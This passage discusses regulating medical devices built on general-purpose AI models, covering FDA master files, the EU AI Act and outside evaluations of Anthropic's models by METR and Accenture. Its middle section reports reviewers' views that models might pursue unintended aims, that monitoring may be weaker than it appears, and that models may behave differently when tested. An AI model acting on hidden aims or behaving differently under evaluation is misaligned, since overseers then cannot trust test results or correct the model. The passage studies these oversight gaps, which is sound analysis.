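The device maker can also test the model itself on stored cases with known answers. By the formula used earlier for mammography, it would need about 800 cases to detect a rise in serious errors from 1 to 2 percent, and could run them on the day of an update. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take about 8,000. These tests avoid the long wait for patients' diagnoses, but they can't reveal errors in situations the stored cases don't include.

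The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it information about their models in a "master file". With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

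Master files already let suppliers share trade secrets with the FDA without showing them to customers. The FDA might therefore know about a model's weakness when the device maker does not, even though the device maker is responsible for the product. A file is useful only if the supplier updates it with each new version of the model. A developer that earns little from medicine has few reasons to take on this work, so a voluntary scheme could leave out the models that device makers most want to use.

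The EU's approach is less voluntary. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required most developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and can inspect that developer's premises. National authorities generally supervise the rest, including a medical device built on another developer's model.

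### What outside reviewers of these models may see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. These reviews show how much an outside reviewer can learn about a model that other companies build into their products. But they concern catastrophic harm, so a hospital couldn't use them to judge whether a model drafts accurate X-ray reports.

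In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

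The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. Models may also behave differently when tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

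Giving auditors wider access doesn't necessarily let the public check their conclusions. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors move faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

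METR has published disagreements with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

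In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a workplace with some of those employees. METR's critical reports are evidence that its staff can resist these ties, but they don't answer Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic can still decide how to respond to a bad finding or end the arrangement.

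Payment is a clearer problem with Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't exist yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. The Gujarat experiment suggests starting with a central fund and having someone other than the company assign the evaluator.

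Unlike METR, the FDA can refuse to authorise a device, but under its current idea it might see only what a model's developer volunteers. It could ask device makers to use models whose developers let outside evaluators send the agency their unredacted findings in confidence. The FDA could then consider this evidence when deciding whether to authorise a device, without competitors seeing it.
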